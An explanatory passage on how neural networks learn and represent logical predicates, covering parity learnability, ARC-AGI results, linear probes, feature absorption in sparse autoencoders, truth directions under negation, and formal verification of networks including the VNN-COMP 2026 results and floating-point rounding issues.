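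Parity is difficult for another reason. The examples contain the information needed to identify the predicate, but gradient descent has trouble extracting it. A parity predicate is true when an odd number of the features in some chosen group are true. "Pedestrian or red light, but not both" is the parity of two features. With 20 features there are 2²⁰ possible groups, so the bound for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 is about 169 examples, fewer than for conjunctions. A program that treats each label as an equation about which features belong to the group can usually solve for the group from slightly more than 20 random examples.

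To see why, suppose g(x) measures how strongly one weight in an untrained network affects the network's final sum on input x. The labels influence the weight's update only through their correlation with g. Over all inputs, any two different parities are uncorrelated, so the squared correlations of g with all 1,048,576 parities add up to at most 1. The correlation with a typical parity is therefore about one in a thousand or less. An average over m random examples has noise of about 1/√m, so a signal of one in a thousand stands out only after about a million examples, as many as there are objects.

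The argument weakens when builders know that the group is small. Twenty features form only 190 pairs, and networks can learn the parity of two features. Parity of many features remains the standard example of a simple rule that ordinary training fails to learn. Tavares and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Julian Miller as evidence that parity is efficiently learnable, but Miller used genetic programming, an evolutionary search over programs, so his result does not show that ordinary training can learn it.

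### Searching for a short rule

An alternative to training a network to favour short rules is to search for such rules directly. AlexNot, a program Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), does this without a neural network. It uses an evolutionary search to find short programs that account for the examples, and it keeps many candidates instead of committing to one. The approach is similar in spirit to Rational Rules, but uses programs instead of logical formulas.

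Case and Danger tested it on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles François Chollet introduced in 2019. In the first two versions, the solver sees two to six pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after". It must work out the rule that turns the first grid into the second and apply that rule to a new grid. The rule amounts to a predicate of pairs, "this grid is the correct result of that one", and every puzzle has a different rule. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. When Case and Danger combined it with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard.

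This kind of search produces a rule that people can read, and it needs no practice problems. Its weakness is that the number of candidate rules grows exponentially with the length of the rule. AlexNot guides the search with built-in pattern-matchers, so it too depends on a bias that its designers chose.

### Rule puzzles in 2026

Much stronger results followed in the same year. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best system in the December 4 contest results, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with a winning score of 24.03% a year earlier. Three other teams also passed 85%. A model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, so a solver can make some progress on these puzzles without a large pretrained model.

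ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small games whose rules and goal the player has to discover by acting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the contest's standard software and 100% with software that carried its reasoning over from one move to the next. The same kind of change raised the score of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon from 49.8% to 97.5%. How well a model learns a rule therefore depends heavily on whether it can keep and reuse what it has worked out.

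An ARC-AGI-3 player can also choose its own examples. This helps with underdetermination, because one well-chosen example can distinguish between hypotheses that all fit many random examples. For the car, a single labelled scene with both a pedestrian and a red light would rule out "pedestrian or red light, but not both".

These scores show that AI systems can infer an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples, but the counting argument still applies. ARC's designers build their rules from ideas that nearly all people share, such as movement, counting and sameness, and a solver succeeds when its bias matches theirs. If someone picked one of the 65,536 predicates of four features at random and labelled nine of the 16 possible objects, any solver would have to guess the other seven labels. A builder's intended meaning of "pedestrian" lies between these two cases. A pretrained model probably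 shares most of it, but may differ on someone in a wheelchair or a cyclist pushing a bicycle.

### Learning a rule and stating it

A learner can apply a rule correctly without being able to state it. Marinescu and colleagues' network outputs a probability for each object and never produces a formula. With four features, an engineer can derive a formula by running the network on all 16 objects, writing down the truth table and simplifying it. There are far too many possible camera images to do this. Griffiths and colleagues therefore recommend that comparisons between people and networks cover what the learner can put into words, as well as accuracy and patterns of error.

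The design of a puzzle determines which of these abilities it measures. An ARC-AGI-2 solver only has to produce the right grid. In a Bongard problem, an older kind of puzzle to which Case and Danger compare ARC, the solver sees six drawings that satisfy a rule and six that do not, and has to state the rule.

Some recent systems do both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the model, an earlier version of GPT-6.2 Astra, wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of each game. It needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the leading entry at the end of June in the contest for small open models plays by writing and running Python code.

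Schema, the software presented in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has a language model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and use the program to plan its moves. The model's weights do not change. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without Schema and 95.35% with it. Second attempts may explain part of the gain, since Schema reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, but they are unlikely to account for an 82-point difference.

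Schema makes its predictions with the same rule it states, so an error in the rule shows up as soon as the game behaves differently from a prediction. When a language model answers directly and then explains its answer, the explanation can't be checked this way, because it may have played no part in producing the answer.

A model can state a rule correctly and still misapply it if it fails to recognise the objects the rule mentions. For example, it can infer "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" from three labelled scenes, but drive on because it did not detect a pedestrian in the dark.

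## Testing whether the network learned the intended predicate

A network that misses pedestrians in the dark can still pass every test its builders run, if all their photographs come from daylight. Suppose also that every pedestrian in those photographs is on a zebra crossing, and that the empty roads have no crossings. "There is a zebra crossing" then has the same truth value as "there is a pedestrian" in every photograph. It is a stand-in, a different predicate that agrees with the intended one on the training data. Setting some of the photographs aside as a test set does not help, because the two predicates agree there too. (Hybrid systems have a related fault, in which symbols with the wrong meaning still lead to correct final answers.)

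### Inputs on which the candidates disagree

To tell the two predicates apart, a tester needs scenes on which they differ, such as a pedestrian away from any crossing or a crossing with nobody on it. The builders can get such scenes most easily from their own data, by keeping one combination of features out of training, such as a pedestrian together with a red light, and testing on it afterwards. A network that learned "pedestrian or red light, but not both" fails on those scenes, but the method works only for features that someone thought to list.

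Data from another city, season or camera can expose stand-ins that nobody thought of. But many things change at once, so a drop in accuracy does not show whether the cause is darkness, unfamiliar road markings or a different lens.

Changing one thing in an image shows whether the network's output depends on it. For example, the tester takes a photograph of a pedestrian on a crossing and removes only the pedestrian. This makes the intended predicate false, so the output should change. In a second copy, the tester removes only the crossing, and the output should stay the same. Both edits are necessary because a network that always outputs "yes" passes the second test, and a network that outputs "yes" only when it detects both a pedestrian and a crossing passes the first. Editing can also leave smudges that affect the output, so an equally large edit to a patch of sky is a useful control. People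 should relabel the edited images, since the altered digits described earlier showed that a small change can alter what people see.

### Reading and changing activations

These tests don't require access to the network's weights, but someone who has access can also look for the predicate inside the network, usually with a linear probe. This is a single logistic unit that takes the activations at one layer as inputs and is trained on labelled examples while the network's weights stay fixed. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random true case gets a higher output than a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false case above every true one.

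A high probe score shows that the activations contain information about the predicate. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) notes that this does not guarantee that the network uses that information. A camera network's activations probably differ between wet and dry roads, so a probe for "it is raining" might succeed even if rain never affects the output.

The tester also has to rule out that the probe learned the predicate itself instead of reading it from the network. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (*Probing the Geometry of Truth*, 2025) trained four kinds of probe on activations from the language model Llama-3.1-8B to separate true from false statements about animals. All four scored 1.0. On a copy of the model with random weights, they scored between 0.50 and 0.58, so the information came from the model's training.

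Researchers test whether a network uses the information by changing its activations and observing the output. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) gave the language model Mistral-7B prompts that called for the name of a month, and removed the part of its activations that lay along a few directions associated with months. The probability that the next word would be a month fell from 86.1% to 40.9%, while a random removal left it at 86.1%. The model therefore used those directions, though the probability that remained suggests that it also had other ways to reach the answer.

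### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a predicate for which someone has labels. A sparse autoencoder looks for candidates without labels. It is a small second network that turns a list of activations a into a much longer list f, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds a from f:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc), â = W_dec f + b_dec.

The function σ sets negative values, and in some designs small positive ones, to zero. The entries of f are called latents, and a latent fires when its value is above zero. In the basic design, training minimises

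‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is λ times the sum of the latents' values. The second term encourages the autoencoder to describe each input with few latents. Each latent has a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its value.

Researchers usually name a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Those inputs can show what the latent responds to, but not the cases it misses.

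### Words that start with S

Chanin and colleagues looked for such misses using predicates that anyone can check from the spelling, such as "this word starts with S". They gave Google's language model Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. At the new word, they compared linear probes for the 26 letters with the best-matching latents in a set of published autoencoders. None of the autoencoders did as well as the probes.

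In one autoencoder, latent 6510 looked like a detector for S. It did not fire on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT", fired instead.

A small calculation shows how easy this is to overlook. Suppose a latent fires on seven of ten S-words and on no other words. Its recall, the share of S-words it catches, is 7/10 = 0.7. Statisticians use "precision" for the share of a detector's firings that are correct, which here is 7/7 = 1. The F1 score combines the two:

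F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.7 / (1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.82.

Latent 6510 had an F1 score of 0.81. Someone who looks only at the words on which the latent in this example fires will see seven S-words and no mistakes.

### How absorption happens

Chanin and colleagues call this fault feature absorption and attribute it to the sparsity penalty. Let v and r be perpendicular unit vectors, where v is the direction for "starts with S" and r is the direction for everything else about the word "short". The activation for "short" is then v + r.

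An autoencoder that people could easily interpret would have one latent for v and another for r. On "short", both would fire with value 1, the reconstruction would be exact, and the penalty would be 2λ. If the second latent's decoder direction instead points along v + r, that latent can reconstruct the activation alone by firing with value √2 (about 1.41). If the first latent then doesn't fire on this word, the penalty falls to about 1.41λ and the reconstruction is still exact. Nothing changes for other S-words. Training therefore favours a first latent that computes "starts with S and is not 'short'", which would be a more accurate label for it than "starts with S".

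The autoencoder can make the same saving for any S-word that has its own latent. This fits the study's finding that absorption was more common in autoencoders with more latents and in those that allowed fewer latents to fire at once.

Chanin and colleagues also reproduced the fault in artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

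An intervention confirmed that the language model was using the information about the first letter of "short", and that the fault was in the autoencoder. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the answer "S" far more than zeroing any other latent did. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the S probe.

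### Measuring absorption

The absorption rate from 2024 divides the number of absorbed words by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. A word counts as absorbed if all the letter's main latents are inactive and zeroing one other latent has clearly the largest effect. That other latent must also point partly along the probe's direction. Suppose the probe classifies all ten S-words correctly, but the main latents are inactive on three of them, so recall is 0.7. The absorption rate is 30% if all three missed words are absorbed and 10% if only one is.

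Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. They think their measured rate is probably too low, because their metric doesn't count cases where the main latent still fires weakly or where several latents absorb the feature together. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already moved the letter information from the word to the position of the answer.

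*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, drops the intervention to avoid these limits. It measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. If the main latents contribute M and other latents contribute A, an affected word scores A/(A + M). For example, if M is 1 and A is 3, the score is 0.75. The autoencoder's absorption score is the average over all the words that the probe gets right. This measure works at every layer, but it no longer checks that the model uses the absorbed information. Its default settings also count any other latent with a positive contribution, so small accidental overlaps can raise the score.

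Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. The Matryoshka design had the least absorption at the usual levels of sparsity. It has to rebuild the activations from a small set of latents alone, and also from larger sets that include those latents, which tends to keep the first latents general. Adding latents made absorption worse in the other six designs but only slightly worse in the Matryoshka design.

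### How far newer designs reduce it

Dalili and Mahdavi replace single latents with groups of six and limit the number of active groups, so using several latents within a group doesn't count further towards the limit. On the small language model GPT-2, in 8.7% of cases a letter's main latents were nearly or completely inactive while another took over, compared with 21.4% for the best conventional design they trained. On Mistral-7B, the share was 4.4%, against 17.0% for an autoencoder from earlier work. However, when reconstructed activations replaced the originals, GPT-2 kept 98.7% of its predictive performance, compared with 99.7% for the best conventional design. Written descriptions of the groups also predicted their activity less accurately, at 83.2% against 86.3% to 88.4%.

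*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) presents a design in which a specific latent can fire only if the general latent above it fires too. This would keep the "starts with S" latent from missing the word "short" if training placed the "short" latent under it, but nothing guarantees that placement. Absorption was about the same as in the Matryoshka design, and lower when the autoencoder was small. Many of the latents never fired.

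The ranking of designs varies between tests. Matryoshka did best on Gemma-2-2B, but in Dalili and Mahdavi's test on GPT-2, another conventional design had less of this near-complete absorption. An engineer who relies on latents should therefore measure absorption on the model they are using.

Rates are also comparable only if they refer to the same fault. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for the case where a general latent replaces the specific ones. Suppose k specific concepts are active together, and each adds its own part, of size α, to a shared direction. With a penalty of λ for each latent that fires, separate latents cost λk and leave no error. One general latent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, which is cheaper when

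λ > α²k/(k − 1).

If "apple" and "pear" are both active and α = 1, a single "fruit" latent gives a lower loss when the penalty is above 2. The opposite problem occurs when an S latent does not activate on "short", because the specific latent has replaced the general one.

### Truth directions and the logical connectives

Researchers have also looked inside language models for a much broader predicate, "this statement is true". In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported that linear probes can separate true from false statements, and they tested whether the probability of the text could stand in for truth. For statements about Spanish-English translations, probability and truth had a correlation of 0.95, so a probe trained on likely and unlikely text also separated true from false statements accurately. On datasets where true statements tended to be less probable than false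 ones, the same kind of probe did worse than chance.

A direction that represents truth should also work on negated statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In the 32-layer model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements from layer 4 onwards, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. A probe that detected whether the city and country belong together would produce these results, because they belong together in true plain statements and in false negated ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their opposites makes a probe rely less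 on such proxies for truth.

Bao and colleagues ran a similar test on six topics. Probes for Llama-2-7B failed to carry over to negated statements on all six, those for Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on four, and those for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct succeeded on all six. The standard was lenient, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success. Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the models, but the choice of layer may explain some of them. They probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, and Poulis and colleagues found that at the same layer of the instruction-trained version, a direction that reverses under negation was still as prominent as one that does not. The comparison is suggestive at best, because all of Poulis and colleagues' negated statements were about cities.

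Probes have less trouble with conjunction. In both studies, probes trained on single statements also worked on pairs joined by "and". Bao and colleagues found that they worked on pairs joined by "or" too, but less well on three topics. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) cites a test by Junias and Pacheco in which language models did best on answers joined by "and", worse on "or", and very badly on negated combinations. This makes it more plausible that the models, and not only the probes, have difficulty with "or". The test also matters for the traffic rule, because the car may drive on only when there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light, which is a negated combination.

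A simpler predicate can also stand in for counting. A model can judge "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" by checking whether both cities are in France. A probe trained on such two-city statements scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The information was present in the activations, but the first probe had learned a direction that did not work well on the longer lists.

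### Faults in the model and faults in the tool

Comparing the network's output with the reading of its activations helps to locate a fault:

| Network's output | Reading of activations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | No fault on these inputs |
| right | wrong | The tool misses the information, or the network reaches the answer another way |
| wrong | right | The information is present, but the network does not use it properly |
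| wrong | wrong | The network may lack the information, or the tool may also be at fault |

The word "short" belongs in the second row. A second tool, the linear probe, found the information that latent 6510 had missed. Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' answers, so their failed probes could belong in either the second row or the fourth. They found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement changes the truth direction. For simple facts, the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one, so a probe may fail merely because the prompt's wording has changed.

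A tool can also stop working when engineers change the network. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero so that a model needs less computation, changes the activations that an autoencoder was trained on. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) found in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* that removing the smallest weights without considering the activations did the most damage to existing autoencoders. They warn that 5% of the latents can behave incorrectly even when the reconstruction score is 0.99. A carmaker that prunes its network after inspecting it would therefore need to inspect it again.

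### What a passed test licenses

If a network makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen scenes, a tester can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, because a network with a 1% error rate has only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing. Like the learning guarantees described earlier, this result applies only to scenes from the same source and only to the overall error rate. To make the same claim about scenes with both a pedestrian and a red light, the tester would need 300 scenes of that kind.

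Results from inside a network should be compared with results from a method that is expected to fail. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or firing patterns were restricted to random values. The random versions scored about as well as the trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and changing the model's output (0.73 against 0.72). Such scores are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own predicates.

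Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the true features. On artificial data, Korznikov and colleagues found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), none of 200 training runs recovered the full set of features, even though reconstruction was nearly perfect.

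Benchmark scores can be misleading. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of the tests in SAEBench and found that scores on two of them, both measures of how well latents separate concepts, could fall as an autoencoder trained longer. The audit left out the absorption score because it diagnoses one specific fault and does not measure overall quality.

A latent that fires on exactly the right examples may still have the wrong extension. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between separating a concept from everything else in the data and matching it in the whole space of possible activations. A latent can separate the concept perfectly in the data while also covering large regions that contain no data. If a new kind of scene falls in such a region, the latent will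 fire whether or not there is a pedestrian, and more tests on the old kinds of scene will not reveal the error.

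## Proving that a trained network meets a specification

A proof, unlike a test on sampled scenes, covers every input in a stated set, but someone first has to write down the set and the required behaviour. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the usual form of such a specification for a network f:

x ∈ D_in → f(x) ∈ D_out.

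The first part of a specification, the precondition, limits the inputs it covers. The second part, the postcondition, limits the outputs the network may give for those inputs. An input that meets the precondition but leads to a forbidden output is a counterexample.

The property that researchers prove most often is local robustness. It concerns one input c, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and requires the network to give every slightly altered version the same label:

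‖x − c‖ ≤ ε → label(x) = label(c).

Here ‖x − c‖ is the size of the alteration, often measured as the largest change to any one pixel. Even a tiny ε covers too many images to try one by one. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values. If each can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² versions of the picture.

Local robustness does not require the label of c to be correct, so a network that outputs "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust. The property also depends on a good choice of ε, because too large a value includes images that people would label differently, as with the altered digits described earlier.

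### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and answers "true", "false" or "unknown". In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier sound if the specification holds whenever the verifier answers "true", and complete if it answers "true" whenever the specification holds. Neither property is much use alone, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" is complete.

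An unsound verifier can approve a dangerous network, while an incomplete one only leaves some questions unanswered. A complete verifier may still be slow. PyRAT's developers, for example, describe their tool as complete for a common class of networks in the sense that it always reaches an answer "given enough time" (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

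### One proof by hand

The network that checks whether two inputs are equal has two neurons, one for each direction of difference. Adding their outputs gives

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the precondition is that both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and the postcondition is y ≤ 0.3.

The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest value each quantity can take. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and so does x₂ − x₁. Each ReLU therefore outputs a value between 0 and 0.2, and their sum is at most 0.4. This bound is correct but too weak to prove y ≤ 0.3. It doesn't show that the specification fails either, because there may be no input that produces 0.4.

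The bound is loose because the two neurons cannot both reach 0.2 on the same input. The first is positive only if x₁ is larger, and the second only if x₂ is larger. We can prove the specification by treating these as separate cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron outputs 0 and y = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.2. If x₁ ≤ x₂, the first outputs 0 and y = x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0.2. The cases cover every allowed input, so y ≤ 0.2 always holds, which is a tighter bound than the specification requires.

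Passing bounds from layer to layer in this way is called bound propagation. The better tools use straight lines as bounds instead of fixed numbers. If z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) never exceeds 0.5z + 0.1, and ReLU(−z) never exceeds −0.5z + 0.1. Adding the two lines cancels z and gives y ≤ 0.2. The lines account for how one neuron rises as the other falls, so this method doesn't need to split the problem into cases.

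### Branch and bound

Linear bounds are not always enough. Suppose we replace the second neuron, so that

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

and ask for a proof that y ≤ 0.25 on the same inputs. Fixed intervals again give 0.4. The lines add up to x₁ − 0.3, which can be as large as 0.3, so they fail too. The remedy is to split the problem and compute new bounds for each part:

| Case | What y becomes | Bound | Result |
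|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0.2 | proved |
| x₁ ≥ x₂ | x₁ − x₂ + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0.3 | split again |
| x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ − x₂ | 0.2 | proved |
| x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 2x₁ − 1 | 0.2 | proved |

This procedure is called branch and bound. It splits a case only when the current bound is too weak, so the proof needed three final cases instead of the four that two neurons could produce.

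If n neurons could each be on or off, a proof may have to cover up to 2ⁿ cases, more than a billion for n = 30. A neuron whose input stays positive, or stays negative, for every network input the precondition allows doesn't need to be split into two cases. A smaller ε usually leaves fewer neurons undecided, which makes a proof easier. A large network with few undecided neurons can therefore be easier to verify than a small one with many.

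In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verification for ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. But networks can compute logical formulas, so a method that could always quickly find a counterexample or rule one out could also quickly decide whether any given formula can be true. No one knows whether such a method exists, which is the P versus NP problem. The theorem is about the hardest cases, and the networks engineers want to verify may be easier.

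### What the 2026 competition measured

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 of its guesses are right.

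The organisers ran 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 instances and 467 networks, from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, proving the specification in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. But nearly a third of the instances concern a single network with about 4,000 parameters that classifies sentences. The winner solved all of those and 91% of the rest.

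The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 instances without a wrong answer. Its two developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, runs a quick search for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds, with no branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982, which suggests that proofs are harder to find than counterexamples. Part of that gap may come from hardware, as SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

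The winner's results varied widely between sets of instances:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (45) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large photo classifier (1) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photo classifiers with 100 classes (2) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers (2) | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
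| Traffic-sign classifiers (3) | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Size alone does not explain these differences. The largest network was not hard to verify on its 18 specifications, some of which allow only a few pixels to change. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, with two or three layers, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Large language models are also transformers, and are far larger.

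No tool proved any of the 45 specifications for the traffic-sign classifiers, which restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1. At least 36 of the specifications are false, so better verifiers could prove at most the remaining nine. The networks are between 82% and 96% accurate on German signs, but small changes to the pixels can make them misread a sign.

Another set consists of six image classifiers whose training was meant to make them easier to verify. Its designers deliberately included specifications that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle within 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 specifications.

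### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. Agate gave 955 such answers, which its developer blames on a late bug that garbled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum gave 58, and the winner gave one.

These counts can include false proofs. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they reject a claimed proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 specifications, while the winner reported 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full credit. But the team that proposed these instances had removed most images with known counterexamples, and it warns that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may therefore have made a real advance, or its proofs may contain an undetected error.

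A counterexample doesn't have this problem, because anyone can run the network on it. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for verifiers to also output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Some of the competition's results contradict each other. In a smaller second track, Ladner and colleagues list 50 specifications about adaptive cruise control, the system that keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. The winner reported 34 proofs, and two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one specification had both a proof and a counterexample, yet none of these tools lost points.

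One tool's proof can conflict with another's counterexample because of rounding. Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits. The organisers therefore rerun each counterexample in reference software. If the output meets the conditions for a counterexample only when they allow an error of up to 0.0001, the tool that found it gets its points, but the opposing proof also stands.

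Rounding can break properties that clearly hold in exact arithmetic. The function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of a logistic unit, never decreases as x grows. Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for an x slightly above 15. The order of operations can also change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the computer subtracts first. The order may depend on the hardware and software, and on some systems it changes from run to run. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier that is sound for the real-number network can be unsound for the deployed one, even if it correctly handles the rounding in its own calculations.

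How much this matters in practice is the subject of an experiment in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026). The verifier in question uses a short calculation. Let m be the margin by which the score of the winning class exceeds that of another class, and let L be a limit on how fast that margin can change as the input changes. The label is safe within distance ε if

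m > L · ε

for every other class. Murray and two colleagues had formally proved this verifier correct in earlier work, and it calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. The networks it judges do.

Murray searched for false guarantees on three image classifiers and stopped after finding 30 for each. In every case, the verifier had guaranteed that the label could not change within a distance ε, but the network gave a different label within that distance when run in 32-bit arithmetic. These distances were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far smaller than the usual ε for these networks, which is between 0.14 and 0.3. A search around ordinary test images at the usual distances found no false guarantees.

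Rounding therefore looks like a small risk for normally trained networks, but the verifier does not check that the rounding errors are small. When Murray altered the digit classifier's weights to make these errors larger, its accuracy hardly changed, but at least 24 of its 9,549 guarantees at the usual distance were false. A carmaker has more reason to worry about a network from a supplier it does not fully trust than about one it trained itself.

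Murray fixes this by adding a term to the right-hand side for the largest change that rounding could make to the result anywhere within ε. The new check rejected every guarantee that the experiment had refuted, and it had little downside on most networks. It applies only to fully connected networks with simple activation functions such as ReLU.

Another approach is to verify the program code itself, using tools that software engineers already use to find bugs. Manino and colleagues tried eight such tools on 912 pieces of neural network code, the largest of which was a network with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%, so roughly one in five definite verdicts was wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer, so they are far behind the verifiers that ignore rounding.

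### Writing "stop sign" in pixels

All of these methods need a precondition that a computer can evaluate, such as "every pixel is within ε of its value in this photograph". "There is a stop sign in view" is not such a precondition. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a definition in pixels would have to cover every position, shape and orientation of a stop sign. If someone could write that definition, they would not need a neural network to recognise stop signs.

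Xie and colleagues use a second network to represent the predicate. Suppose f drives the car, and g is a separate network trained only to detect stop signs. The requirement becomes "if g outputs yes, f must output decelerate", which involves only the inputs and outputs of the two networks. They call g a specification network, and suggest that carmakers could train such networks themselves, take them from public collections, or get them from regulators and testing bodies.

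Their language for these requirements, NESAL, has three parts: a precondition on the inputs, a list of networks to run, and a postcondition that can mention all the outputs. The traffic rule needs two specification networks, g_P for pedestrians and g_R for red lights:

{x₁ = x₂ = x₃}
y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g_P(x₂) ∧ y₃ ← g_R(x₃)
{(y₂ = yes ∨ y₃ = yes) → y₁ = stop}

The first line gives all three networks the same image, and the last line is the rule (P ∨ R) → S, with network outputs in place of facts about the road.

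To check such a statement, the verifier gives every neuron in every network a variable and writes equations relating each neuron to the ones before it. A solver then searches for values that satisfy the precondition and all the equations but violate the postcondition. Any such values include an image that breaks the rule, and if none exist, the statement holds for every image.

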